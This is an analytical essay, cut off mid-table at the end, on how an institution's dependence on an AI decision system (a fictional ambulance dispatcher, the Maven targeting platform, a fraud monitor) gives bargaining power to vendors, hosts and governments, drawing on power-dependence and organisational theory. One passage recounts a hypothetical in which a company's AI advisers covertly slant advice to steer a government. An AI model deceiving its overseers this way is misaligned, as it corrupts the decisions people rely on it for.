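# How institutional dependence on an AI decision system can give power to whoever controls it

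## What it means for an institution to depend on an AI decision system

An AI decision system is an AI system whose outputs an institution acts on, whether it recommends actions to a person or decides by itself. Institutions adopt such systems to decide faster, detect trouble earlier, allocate scarce resources and keep working under stress. After some years, an institution may be unable to manage without the system. Whoever can withhold, change or direct the system may then gain influence over the institution, even though the AI has not taken control and may be working exactly as its makers intended. People disagree about whether that influence amounts to power and who would hold it.

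A fictional example, in which all numbers are invented, helps to keep the parts separate. A mid-sized country has one national agency for ambulances and hospital beds, and the agency leases an AI system from a foreign vendor. The system dispatches ambulance crews, detects outbreaks from patterns in emergency calls, assigns patients to beds and keeps the service running when a storm closes roads. The vendor runs the system on servers rented from a cloud host. Five people at the agency manage the system's settings. The law allows the agency's director to overrule any dispatch and to cancel the lease.

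### Using the system and depending on it

In the first year the agency runs the system alongside its old control rooms, where trained dispatchers can still do the job with a map and a telephone. Every emergency call already passes through the system. If it stopped, crews would typically take ten minutes to reach a patient instead of nine. By the sixth year the agency has closed most of the control rooms and the older dispatchers have retired. Crews now typically arrive in eight minutes, but without the system they would take nineteen.

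The agency uses the system equally in both years, since every call goes through it, but depends on it far more in the sixth year than in the first. Dependence is how much an institution would lose if it lost the system, given the alternatives it has. By subtraction, that loss is roughly one minute per patient in the first year and eleven in the sixth. The system's improvement accounts for only one of the ten additional minutes. The other nine come from the alternative getting worse. An institution can therefore become more dependent on a system that has not improved at all, and counting the decisions that pass through the system would not reveal this.

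The alternative in this sum is the fallback, the way the institution would do the work if the system stopped. Fallbacks are easy to overrate. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, calls the loss of human judgment and expertise that follows adoption "capability debris". The skilled staff have left, taking their tacit knowledge with them, and the remaining staff have lost some confidence in their own decisions, so removing the system does not restore these abilities, although organisations often assume it will. Even if the agency still has its paper procedure, the director can't assume that anyone could run a night shift with it.

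The agency could also lease a rival product, but it would face a switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance of changing systems. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes one source of this cost for individuals who rely on AI assistants. If they can't take the history a system has built up with them, they lose years of small calibrations when they leave. The agency could similarly lose six years of corrections about which bridges flood and which hospitals under-report their free beds.

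A system is indispensable when it is so hard to replace that the institution could not do its essential work without it. Whether the agency has reached that point is a judgment call, because at nineteen minutes crews still go out, but some patients die who would have lived. It also depends on the length and timing of the outage. Losing the system for an hour on a quiet Tuesday is a nuisance, but losing it for a week in the storm season could be a disaster.

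### Legal authority and the practical ability to act

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior holds formal authority throughout. She learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns enough to make a good recommendation with probability *e*. She picks the option she prefers if she is informed, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate suggests for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate's recommendation therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

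Suppose that the director's staff can properly examine one dispatch in twenty, so that *E* is 0.05, and that the system has a sound recommendation nine times in ten. Then the system's recommendation settles about 86 per cent of dispatches, even though the director keeps the legal right to overrule it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in an ambulance service. The analogy is limited because their subordinate is a person with private interests, and the superior defers only while those interests do not conflict too much with her own. A dispatch system has no such interests, so the interests at stake would be those of the people who chose what it optimises.

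Lack of information weakens the director's control over single dispatches, and lack of an alternative weakens her control over the whole arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable substitute. The director could cancel the lease this afternoon, but at eleven minutes per patient, she won't. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no measurements. They do not treat this outcome as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to stop. Their test is whether the institution could reverse the delegation in practice, whatever its formal rights.

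An institution can have one of these weaknesses without the other. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that one must always specify who has control and at what level. The agency might leave nearly every dispatch to the system and still enforce its own policy that villages get the same response times as cities. Or its staff might be able to overrule any single dispatch but be unable to change the goal that the system pursues across all of them.

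### The levers, and who can hold them

A controller is a person, company or government that can withhold, change or direct the system. There may be several at once, because different parties can act on the system in different ways.

| Lever | Effect at the fictional agency | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system off | Dispatch reverts to the remaining staff and the paper procedure | The vendor, the cloud host, a government with legal power over either, the agency's director |
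| Updating it | The system may rank the same emergency call differently from one week to the next | The vendor; the agency too, if its contract lets it keep an older version |
| Setting defaults and objectives | The system cuts the average wait, or the longest wait, at the expense of the other | The vendor, the settings team |
| Seeing its data | The viewer learns where crews, beds and outbreaks are, and how often staff overrule the system | The vendor, the settings team, possibly the host |
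| Setting price and terms of use | Staying becomes dearer, or the vendor rules out some uses | The vendor; a government, through licences or sanctions |

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, drew up a similar list for armed forces that buy commercial models. A supplier can build refusals and use limits into the model, change its behaviour through updates, and suspend, narrow or reprice access. It can also leave the customer unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or altered an output. More subtly, staff can gradually adjust their expectations to what the dominant product will and won't do, without anyone intending it. Wei and Shu argue that ordinary business decisions can cause all of this without bad intent. They base their case on reasoning and public disputes rather than experiments. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) similarly warns governments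 choosing whether to buy a language model that the vendor may change its prices, alter the system's performance or suspend service without notice.

*A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, a forum post by an independent researcher, examines the standard terms of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On the researcher's reading, OpenAI may update its services unilaterally, and a customer who loses important functions as a result has only one remedy, to terminate on thirty days' notice. That remedy protects the agency in its first year, but by the sixth year using it would harm the agency's own patients. An agency that runs a model on its own machines no longer depends on a host, but it still depends on the licensor. The same post notes that Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama 3.3 model allows Meta to terminate after a breach, and the user must then delete the model.

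The vendor is the obvious controller, but events in June 2026 showed that governments and hosting companies can also cut off access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government ordered the AI company to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and that the company complied by disabling them for every customer. LBC (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". AWS, as the host, was therefore also able to cut off access, although it did so at Anthropic's request. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the producing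 state grants and can withdraw within days.

A government other than the vendor's own can also prompt a suspension. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after new European Union sanctions, then restored them within days, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Such episodes support only limited conclusions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes orders to suspend core digital services as rare and always very narrow, and the parties sometimes dispute whether a suspension took place. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, but Microsoft's president said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's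 *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

The last candidate is the settings team inside the agency. Aghion and Tirole draw on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials may have substantial control over the machinery of administration even though they own none of it. If the team's five members raise the weight that the system gives to average waiting time, ambulances will drift from the countryside towards the capital, where each one reaches more people. No minister has to approve the change, and anyone who noticed it might take it for a technical adjustment.

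These positions are far from equal. The vendor, the host or a government with power over them can each stop the system alone, but keeping it running requires all of them to cooperate. Fewer parties can steer it, and in the example these are mainly the vendor and the settings team. A controller may also gain nothing from stopping or steering the system.

### Structural power and lobbying

Suppose the health ministry drafts a rule requiring the vendor to let inspectors examine its dispatch model. An official remembers the nineteen minutes, wonders whether the vendor would leave the country rather than comply, and deletes the requirement. The vendor has made no threat and may never learn that the requirement existed. This kind of influence is called structural power. It comes from one's position in an arrangement others rely on, and it can work without any order or threat.

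The political economist Susan Strange used the term more broadly, to mean "the power to decide how things shall be done" (quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). In her sense, the vendor would also have structural power if all the country's hospitals came to use its categories of urgency to plan and report. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to the AI industry, where chips, data centres and cloud platforms limit what everyone else can build.

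Lobbying is different because it takes deliberate effort, such as hiring lobbyists, winning meetings and making requests. Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, examined how European governments negotiated bank rescues in the 2008 financial crisis and found that differences in lobbying could not explain why the terms varied between countries. Banks had the most structural power where they collectively did nothing, because their failure to organise their own rescue left the government to act and carry the burden.

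The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, whom Woll quotes and disputes, doubt that position alone gives businesses this much power. They argue that the prospect of businesses withdrawing their investment does not show a government which policies to adopt, and that influence over specific choices comes from organised effort. The objection partly applies to the ministry. Officials who feared losing the vendor might delete the inspection clause, but they would not know from that fear alone what replacement would suit the vendor. Woll herself says that structural power depends on what officials believe and has to take effect in actual negotiations. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, adds that dependence is mutual, because firms need access to the markets that states regulate. If the agency is the vendor's largest customer, the vendor also has reason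 to worry about losing it. Woll also warns against inferring power from outcomes, since the official, for example, may have deleted the clause simply because it was badly drafted.

### Three answers to one question

Views differ on who, if anyone, gains power when an agency can no longer do without an AI decision system. One view is that whoever controls the system does, since the party with less to lose from a break can ask for more. It predicts that if the vendor asks for something the agency does not want to give, the agency will usually yield. A second view is that being indispensable is not power, and that the agency can usually refuse such a request. A vendor may be impossible to replace and still have no usable threat, no freedom under its contract, or no say in what the agency decides. A third view is that nobody ends up in control, because the agency, the vendor and the governments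 behind them all come to rely on an arrangement that none of them can steer. People lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence, a process known as gradual disempowerment. This view predicts that neither the vendor nor the agency will be able to direct what follows from the vendor's request. None of the three views requires an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control against the will of the people responsible for it, or an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately with AI's help.

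## The view that power goes to whoever controls the system

Suppose the vendor asks the agency for a copy of every emergency call from the past six years. People who think power goes to whoever controls the system expect the vendor to get the records, or something close. Most of their reasoning is older than modern AI and comes from sociologists who studied friendships and factories.

### Power as the other side's dependence

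Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power lies in the relation between two parties, and objected to describing people or groups as powerful in general. The same company may dominate an ambulance agency and do whatever its bank tells it, so to describe its power we have to specify whom it has power over. Emerson traced power to dependence. On his definition, B depends on A more when B cares more about something that A can help or hinder, and less when B can easily get that thing elsewhere. The expense and effort of getting it elsewhere, including those of switching, also count.

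He then defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set the two quantities equal:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The definition concerns what A could do. Emerson thought that this power exists even when nobody is using it, and that it becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. This makes the theory awkward to check. If the agency and its vendor go six years without such a demand, an observer learns almost nothing about the vendor's power. The vendor may have great power and no reason to use it, or it may have very little.

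Emerson also did not limit power to the matter that causes the dependence. He suggested that someone who depends on a friend for love and respect might follow that friend into crime. If he was right, a company whose software dispatches ambulances could get its way on matters unrelated to that software, such as data protection or tax.

Dependence is usually mutual, so power is too. Emerson called the difference between the two parties' power the power advantage. If they need each other equally, neither has an advantage, but he argued that two parties who badly need each other can still strongly influence each other. He reported experiments in which people conformed to a group more when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Those results fit the theory, but they concern individuals in groups, whose situation is quite different from that of a state agency leasing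 a system.

### Four ways to even out the relation

Emerson expected unbalanced relations to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use its advantage and the weaker party reacts. Each party's dependence varies with what it has at stake and what alternatives it has. He therefore counted four ways to restore the balance, one for each factor on each side.

The weaker party can reduce its dependence by wanting less of what the other provides. For example, a child whose playmate keeps making demands may lose interest in playing together. The agency could give up outbreak detection, but it could hardly do without ambulances. The weaker party can also look for other sources. In Emerson's example, home builders who all borrow from one lender would welcome a second. Similarly, the agency might lease a rival system for two provinces or keep a few control rooms open.

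The agency can instead try to make the vendor need it more. Emerson suggested giving the stronger party status, which is easy to give and which recipients prize. A vendor that has built its advertising around a national ambulance contract will be keener to keep it. The agency can also leave the vendor with fewer alternatives by forming a coalition with the vendor's other customers. If the ambulance services of six countries negotiate as one body, the vendor can't lose one of them without losing all six. Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for this kind of coalition. He insisted that its members have to act as a single party, so six services that only share information have not formed one.

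Emerson said that only the circumstances of a case could show which of these would happen. A defender of the controller view would point out that the agency has already lost the two it could have carried out by itself, because patients won't accept slower ambulances and most of the people who could run a control room have retired. It would have to influence the vendor instead, and a vendor with customers in forty countries may not care much about one of them.

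### Breakdowns in the French tobacco factories

The French sociologist Michel Crozier began surveying tobacco factories in 1956 (Musselin, 2024, *Michel Crozier*). The factories belonged to a monopoly in which nearly everything was decided by rules. Head office set the production targets, and seniority determined who got which post. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his book based on the survey, Crozier identified a machine breakdown as one important event that could not be foreseen in the rules.

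Machines stopped often, partly because the raw material varied so much. After a stoppage of more than an hour and a half, the production workers, most of them women, had to work harder to make up the lost output. If it went on longer, they might have to do unwanted odd jobs for lower pay, or change posts under the seniority rules, which could split up a team. Only the maintenance workers knew how to get a machine going again. The supervisors were formally in charge of the workshop and may have handled its supplies and paperwork well, but they could do nothing about the stoppages, which were the problem workers cared about most. By Crozier's account, one supervisor who was competent and clearly in the right could not even get anyone to listen to a criticism of a maintenance worker.

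The maintenance workers took care to stay necessary. They had the plans and maintenance instructions removed from the workshops. Crozier's researchers looked in three factories for written instructions on setting or repairing the machines and found none, although head office had manuals. Each machine had its own adjustments, which maintenance workers taught one another on the job. The one thing they would not forgive was a production worker trying to adjust her own machine. Crozier thought that, in general, people whose influence rests on handling something unpredictable will try to make themselves indispensable and keep their methods secret.

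In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the book's English edition, he also concluded that controlling a source of uncertainty gives more power when there are few other sources. Experts whose work nobody can reduce to rules therefore have the most power where rules cover everything else. The fictional agency resembles such a place because its system has made crew movements, bed numbers and storm cover far more predictable. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about the system itself, such as what the next update will change or why it ranked two similar calls differently, and the vendor is best placed to resolve it.

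The breakdowns were not inevitable, however. Crozier remarked that other factories in France and abroad handled comparable problems much better. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* describes meetings in 1949 and 1950 at which French maintenance engineers compared themselves with the Americans. They heard that well-organised American firms put about 80% of their maintenance staff on prevention and 20% on repairs, while even the most progressive French firms did the reverse. Since before the war, engineers had been recommending regular inspections and a logbook of faults for every machine. In a tobacco workshop, such a logbook would have let someone outside the maintenance team learn the work. An AI vendor that withholds documentation or makes its logs hard to export can protect its position in a similar way, whether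 or not it intends to.

The maintenance workers won deference on the shop floor and freedom from interference, and they often acted as leaders among the workers, but they did not choose what the factories produced or how much. Crozier called their power contested and precarious because nobody recognised it as legitimate. The production workers tolerated it partly because a strike without the maintenance team would probably fail, and they showed enough quiet hostility to stop the team from going too far. The case supports the claim that people gain power over those who need a repair when only they can make it, but it gives less support to the idea that such power spreads to everything the organisation does.

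### From breweries to outside suppliers

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues developed Crozier's link between power and the control of uncertainty into a theory about departments. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971) traces the distribution of power in an organisation to its division of labour. On their account, a department gains power from a combination of three things: it copes with uncertainty for other departments, it is hard to substitute, and it is central to their work. A department that handles a difficult problem will gain little power if the rest of the organisation hardly notices the problem, or if a contractor could soon replace the department. The agency's dispatch system meets all three conditions. It copes with the unpredictability of emergencies, it has no ready replacement, and every crew and hospital waits for its output.

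The group tested the theory on small breweries and then on packaging factories. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a 1989 recollection, Hickson explains that these firms all had the same easily understood departments, so the researchers could compare each department across firms. They designed several methods to gather the data, and the project took 22 months of working time. Hickson says that it produced "clear results", but he gives no figures and is describing his own project. He thinks the theory became popular because it put the intuitively obvious into a usable form.

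The results of a later test were more mixed. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities to compare the original theory with a modified one, in which the link between a unit's power and its sources varies with how much the unit controls what others depend on. The evidence partially supported the modified version. For the agency, this would mean that the difficulty of replacing the system adds more to the vendor's power when the vendor actually controls whether and how the system runs.

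A brewery's departments answer to the same management, which can reorganise them, whereas a foreign vendor is outside the agency and deals with it by contract. Resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, extends Emerson's idea to relations of this kind. According to Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, an organisation depends more on an outside supplier when the resource is more important, the supplier has more discretion over it, and there are fewer alternatives. Importance includes both the resource's share of the organisation's total inputs and whether the organisation could carry on without it, so the system may be critical even if the lease is a small item in the agency's budget.

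Discretion is the most important addition. Jaquette notes that every organisation needs electricity, but that the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it. If a law obliged the dispatch vendor to serve the agency on published terms, the agency would need the system just as much, but the vendor would have far less bargaining power. The controller view is therefore most plausible where contracts and regulation place few limits on the controller.

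Pfeffer and Salancik also held that influence inside an organisation goes to the people who bring in resources it can't easily get elsewhere. Jaquette gives the example of the University of Arizona, where federal research grants in science and engineering were the largest source of revenue and the scientists had more say than other professors. By the same reasoning, the agency's settings team might gain standing over the medical staff because only its five members know how to get the vendor to fix a fault.

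### What the controller could ask for

A small calculation shows how much all this might be worth. Let *V* be the value of the ambulance service to the agency with the system running, after it has paid for the lease, and let *F* be its value if the agency had to use its fallback. Put *V* at 100. The vendor now asks for something that is not in the contract. A break would cost the agency *V* − *F*, so it would rather concede anything smaller than that. If the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, the vendor can extract

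(*V* − *F*) / 2

At first the control rooms are still staffed and *F* is 90, so the vendor can extract 5. Some years later the fallback has decayed and *F* is 40. The vendor can now extract 30, six times as much, although the system is no better.

Suppose a rival product appears that would be worth 95 to the agency, with a switching cost of 20. The agency's best alternative rises from 40 to 75, and the concession falls to 12.5, even if the agency never switches. *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980) gives the example of a parish priest who becomes able to leave the Church without penalty. The bishop loses much of his authority even over a priest who stays, because a person with a real alternative bargains differently from day to day. The switching cost matters as much as the rival's quality. At a switching cost of 55 or more, the rival would be no better than the decayed fallback.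 Below that point, every extra unit of switching cost adds half a unit to the concession the incumbent can ask for, so the incumbent has a reason to make switching harder.

So far the vendor has had nothing to lose. If a break would cost it 20, say in fees and reputation, the agency can use that. Write *A* for the agency's best alternative and *L* for the vendor's loss, and the concession becomes

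(*V* − *A* − *L*) / 2

With only the decayed fallback, the figure falls from 30 to 20. If we measure each side's dependence by what it would lose in a break, the formula gives half of Emerson's power advantage.

| Situation | Agency's best alternative | Vendor's loss from a break | Concession to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Decayed fallback | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Decayed fallback, rival on the market | 75 | 0 | 12.5 |
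| Decayed fallback, vendor values the contract | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Rival on the market, vendor values the contract | 75 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Good fallback, vendor values the contract | 90 | 20 | −5 |

The negative figure in the last row means that the vendor would make the concessions. An agency can ask for better terms if it has a good fallback and the vendor wants its business.

The numbers rest on the strong assumptions that both sides know all the values and can measure them on one scale, and that the vendor is free to break off and would do so. They also treat the vendor as the only controller, though in practice a cloud host might make demands of its own. The equal split is a convention too. A vendor that could make one final offer and walk away might get nearly the whole 60 in the second row, and one that negotiated badly might get 10. With a different split, the concession would still grow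 as the fallback decays and shrink as the vendor comes to need the agency.

The concession doesn't have to be money. The vendor may prefer the call records, a change in health policy, or an exemption from inspection, all of which fit Emerson's account because he doesn't confine power to one domain. A trade like this can suit both sides. The agency might put its loss from handing over six years of call records at 5, while the records are worth 50 to a company that trains dispatch models. Other people who lose from the deal, such as the patients in those records, take no part in the negotiation. An exemption from inspection also helps the vendor because an agency that can't inspect the system will find it harder to prepare a replacement.

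### Influence without a threat

In this calculation somebody makes a demand. Structural power needs none, as with the official who deleted the inspection clause.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of such influence, that of business over government, in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private managers decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Governments depend on those decisions because voters punish them for a slump, but they cannot order companies to expand, so they have to offer inducements. Officials therefore pay attention to what businesses need as an ordinary part of governing, even if no business has lobbied them. In a later article, *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the market automatically punishes reforms that businesses dislike. Managers who expect lower profits invest less, each for private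 reasons, and unemployment rises without anyone having planned to discipline the government.

If a single AI vendor withdrew a dispatch system, the public would know whom to blame, whereas no one company in Lindblom's business community is responsible for the combined effect of thousands of separate investment decisions. The prospect of blame should make withdrawal less likely. But officials can guess one company's wishes much more easily than those of a whole business community. They can look up what the vendor has said about inspections, or telephone its local office and ask.

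Because this influence depends on what officials believe, as Woll noted, their mistakes can increase it. If the agency's fallback is worth 40 but the ministry fears that it is worth only 20, the formula gives the vendor a concession of 40 instead of 30. An agency that has not rehearsed a shutdown for years has no good way to correct the mistake.

The system's defaults are a more mundane source of power. Suppose the software sorts emergencies into five levels of urgency. Dispatchers learn the five levels, hospitals plan their staffing around them, and the ministry starts publishing its statistics by level. The vendor didn't ask for any of this. But anyone who later proposes a sixth level, or a different idea of urgency, has to change the habits of a whole health service, while the vendor can redefine the levels in an update.

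Emerson described how the weaker party may come to accept such things through what he called cost reduction, in which people change their values so that complying hurts less. Staff who once objected that the system favours the average wait over the longest wait may decide after some years that an ambulance service ought to care about the average. Their discomfort goes away, but they remain just as exposed to the next demand. Emerson also thought that dominance could develop without anybody noticing. In his example, two children are each other's only playmate until one of them makes a new friend. The child with two friends slowly starts to get his way because the other child says yes more often, and neither needs to understand why.

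These arguments make the view harder to refute, and Woll's warning against inferring power from outcomes applies to all of them. To tell anticipation from simple agreement, it would help to know what officials had planned before they thought about the vendor. Early drafts of the inspection rule, for example, might show this.

### The argument in current writing on AI

The closest recent statement of the view is Stead and Hobbs's 2026 post, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, treating it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. They write that an actor that controls "indispensable AI infrastructure" may use its position to dictate terms, resist governance and shape political outcomes for the benefit of a narrow group. They include computing power, general-purpose models and AI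 services that governments rely on in this category.

Their main concern is a much larger danger than one agency's trouble with a supplier. They reserve the term "extreme" for cases where AI lets a few people gain power, those people use it to severely disempower the majority, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. They describe dependence as a way both to exert power and to keep it. They suggest that a society may become dependent because it can't function without advanced AI or because the alternatives disappear. These are Emerson's two ingredients of dependence, what a party has at stake and what else it could use, applied to a whole society.

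Stead and Hobbs also report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An agency that switches from one AI vendor to another may therefore still rely on the same cloud host, and very probably on the same chips. Alternatives are scarce at those levels, but the figures are not evidence that any of these companies has extracted a concession from a government.

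80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the organisation, Hadshar describes three ways a small group might come to make all the important decisions. The group might use AI to seize an institution, grow rich enough to sway or bypass institutions, or weaken other people's ability to understand events and coordinate. Hadshar thinks the three could reinforce one another and reports that experts disagree about which matters most.

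One of Hadshar's illustrations is close to the ambulance case. A fictional company, Apex AI, supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers of a council that oversees all American AI development, and it holds three of the council's nine seats. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. However, Apex's systems are covertly slanting their advice in the company's favour, which the controller view does not require. Even with honest advice, the president might have backed down because the council could not have replaced its infrastructure in time, and that would be a purer case of power through dependence.

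Hadshar's economic route resembles Lindblom's argument on a larger scale. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would have a strong reason to look after them and less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed. Emerson's equation implies that the companies would gain power over the government as it came to depend on them, and that citizens would lose power as it stopped depending on them.

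Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative and says power might stay distributed by default, for instance if competition among AI companies remains strong. The article's proposed remedies include contracts between AI companies and governments that keep any one party from gaining too much influence, wider access to the best systems, and data centres in democracies other than the United States. Most of these would give the dependent side more alternatives or limit the supplier's discretion. Hadshar also warns that some remedies could increase other risks. For example, closer government oversight of AI companies may make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

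## How speed, early detection, allocation and continuity each create dependence

The worse an institution's fallback is compared with its AI decision system, the more the system's controller can ask for. Speed, early detection, allocation and continuity each increase the system's advantage over the fallback in a different way, and each gives the controller a different kind of influence. Some good figures exist for what institutions gain from such systems, but very few for what they lose when one becomes unavailable.

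### Speed

The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The data company Palantir is its main software supplier. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone footage. A user then picks a target, compares the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another.

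The best figure on staff comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that in exercises, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise. The corps was firing at practice targets, so the comparison shows what the software can do without enemy interference.

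Figures from combat are larger and harder to interpret. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. But the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has, so Maven alone doesn't explain these totals. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a more specific figure for time saved, citing an air force general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence into a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds.

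Savings like these make human review a larger share of the time a strike takes. Suppose that finding, checking and striking a target takes an hour, including ten minutes for officers to review the evidence. If software cuts the other fifty minutes to one, review grows from a sixth of the total to ten-elevenths, and anyone who wants to go faster will look first at shortening it. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, if all 20 people in the cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Giving every target ten minutes would take about 167 reviewers.

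Commanders could instead use the time saved to make better judgments. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. An officer discussing the army's I Corps on War Room (2026), the Army War College's podcast, said that halving the time staff spend on processing lets them think. CSIS accepts that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse. Whether decisions get worse depends on what commanders ask for, and in Iran they seem to have asked for more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review each target (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

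On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much a longer review would have helped. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Faster targeting also has no clear record of being more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

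The military is retiring older systems as it adopts Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. The Pentagon also uses it for logistics, force readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Officials have described old software going out of use, which doesn't show that people are losing the ability to work without Maven. It is a reasonable guess that soldiers also practise the older methods less, but the public figures don't show whether they do.

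If output rises in proportion to staff, which is a crude assumption, a 20-person cell that lost Maven and went back to the old methods would work at about one per cent of its former pace. Nobody has tried this in a war. The nearest evidence concerns one component, the language model inside Maven, which the Pentagon decided to replace after a dispute with its supplier, Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified networks took a lot of work. More than six months after the dispute, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir says that its software works with many models, so the language model should have been one of the easier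 parts to replace, and replacing the whole platform would presumably take longer.

O'Connor's account also raises doubt about how much the military would lose without Maven. By July, the head of US Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. The armed forces depend heavily on Maven to carry out so many strikes, but losing it could have much less effect on whether they win wars. An institution that treats the number of strikes as a measure of success in war will concede more to its supplier than it needs to.

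Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Toh and Mullins argue that a military that rents its AI has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. Speed adds a subtler influence than ownership, through the order in which options appear. Maven can rank the weapons available for a strike, and an officer with 72 seconds is more likely to accept the top one than an officer with ten minutes. People who can change the ranking would hold more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, and could influence thousands of decisions without giving an order.

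There are also signs of commercial advantage. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that an August 2026 Pentagon memo told agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, and that the company stood to receive up to $244 million without competitive bidding. A supplier might well get such terms because its customer can't easily leave. But it might also get them because its customers like the product, and a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper says "everybody wants this". We can't tell from the memo alone which explanation is right.

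### Early detection

Bank staff who monitor payments for fraud can't read every transaction, so they depend on the system to flag the ones to investigate. Whoever controls the system sets the criteria for flagging, and therefore also determines which transactions the staff never see.

A hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system gives each payment a risk score and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. The vendor then raises the threshold in an update.

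| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds among the alerts | 900 | 700 |
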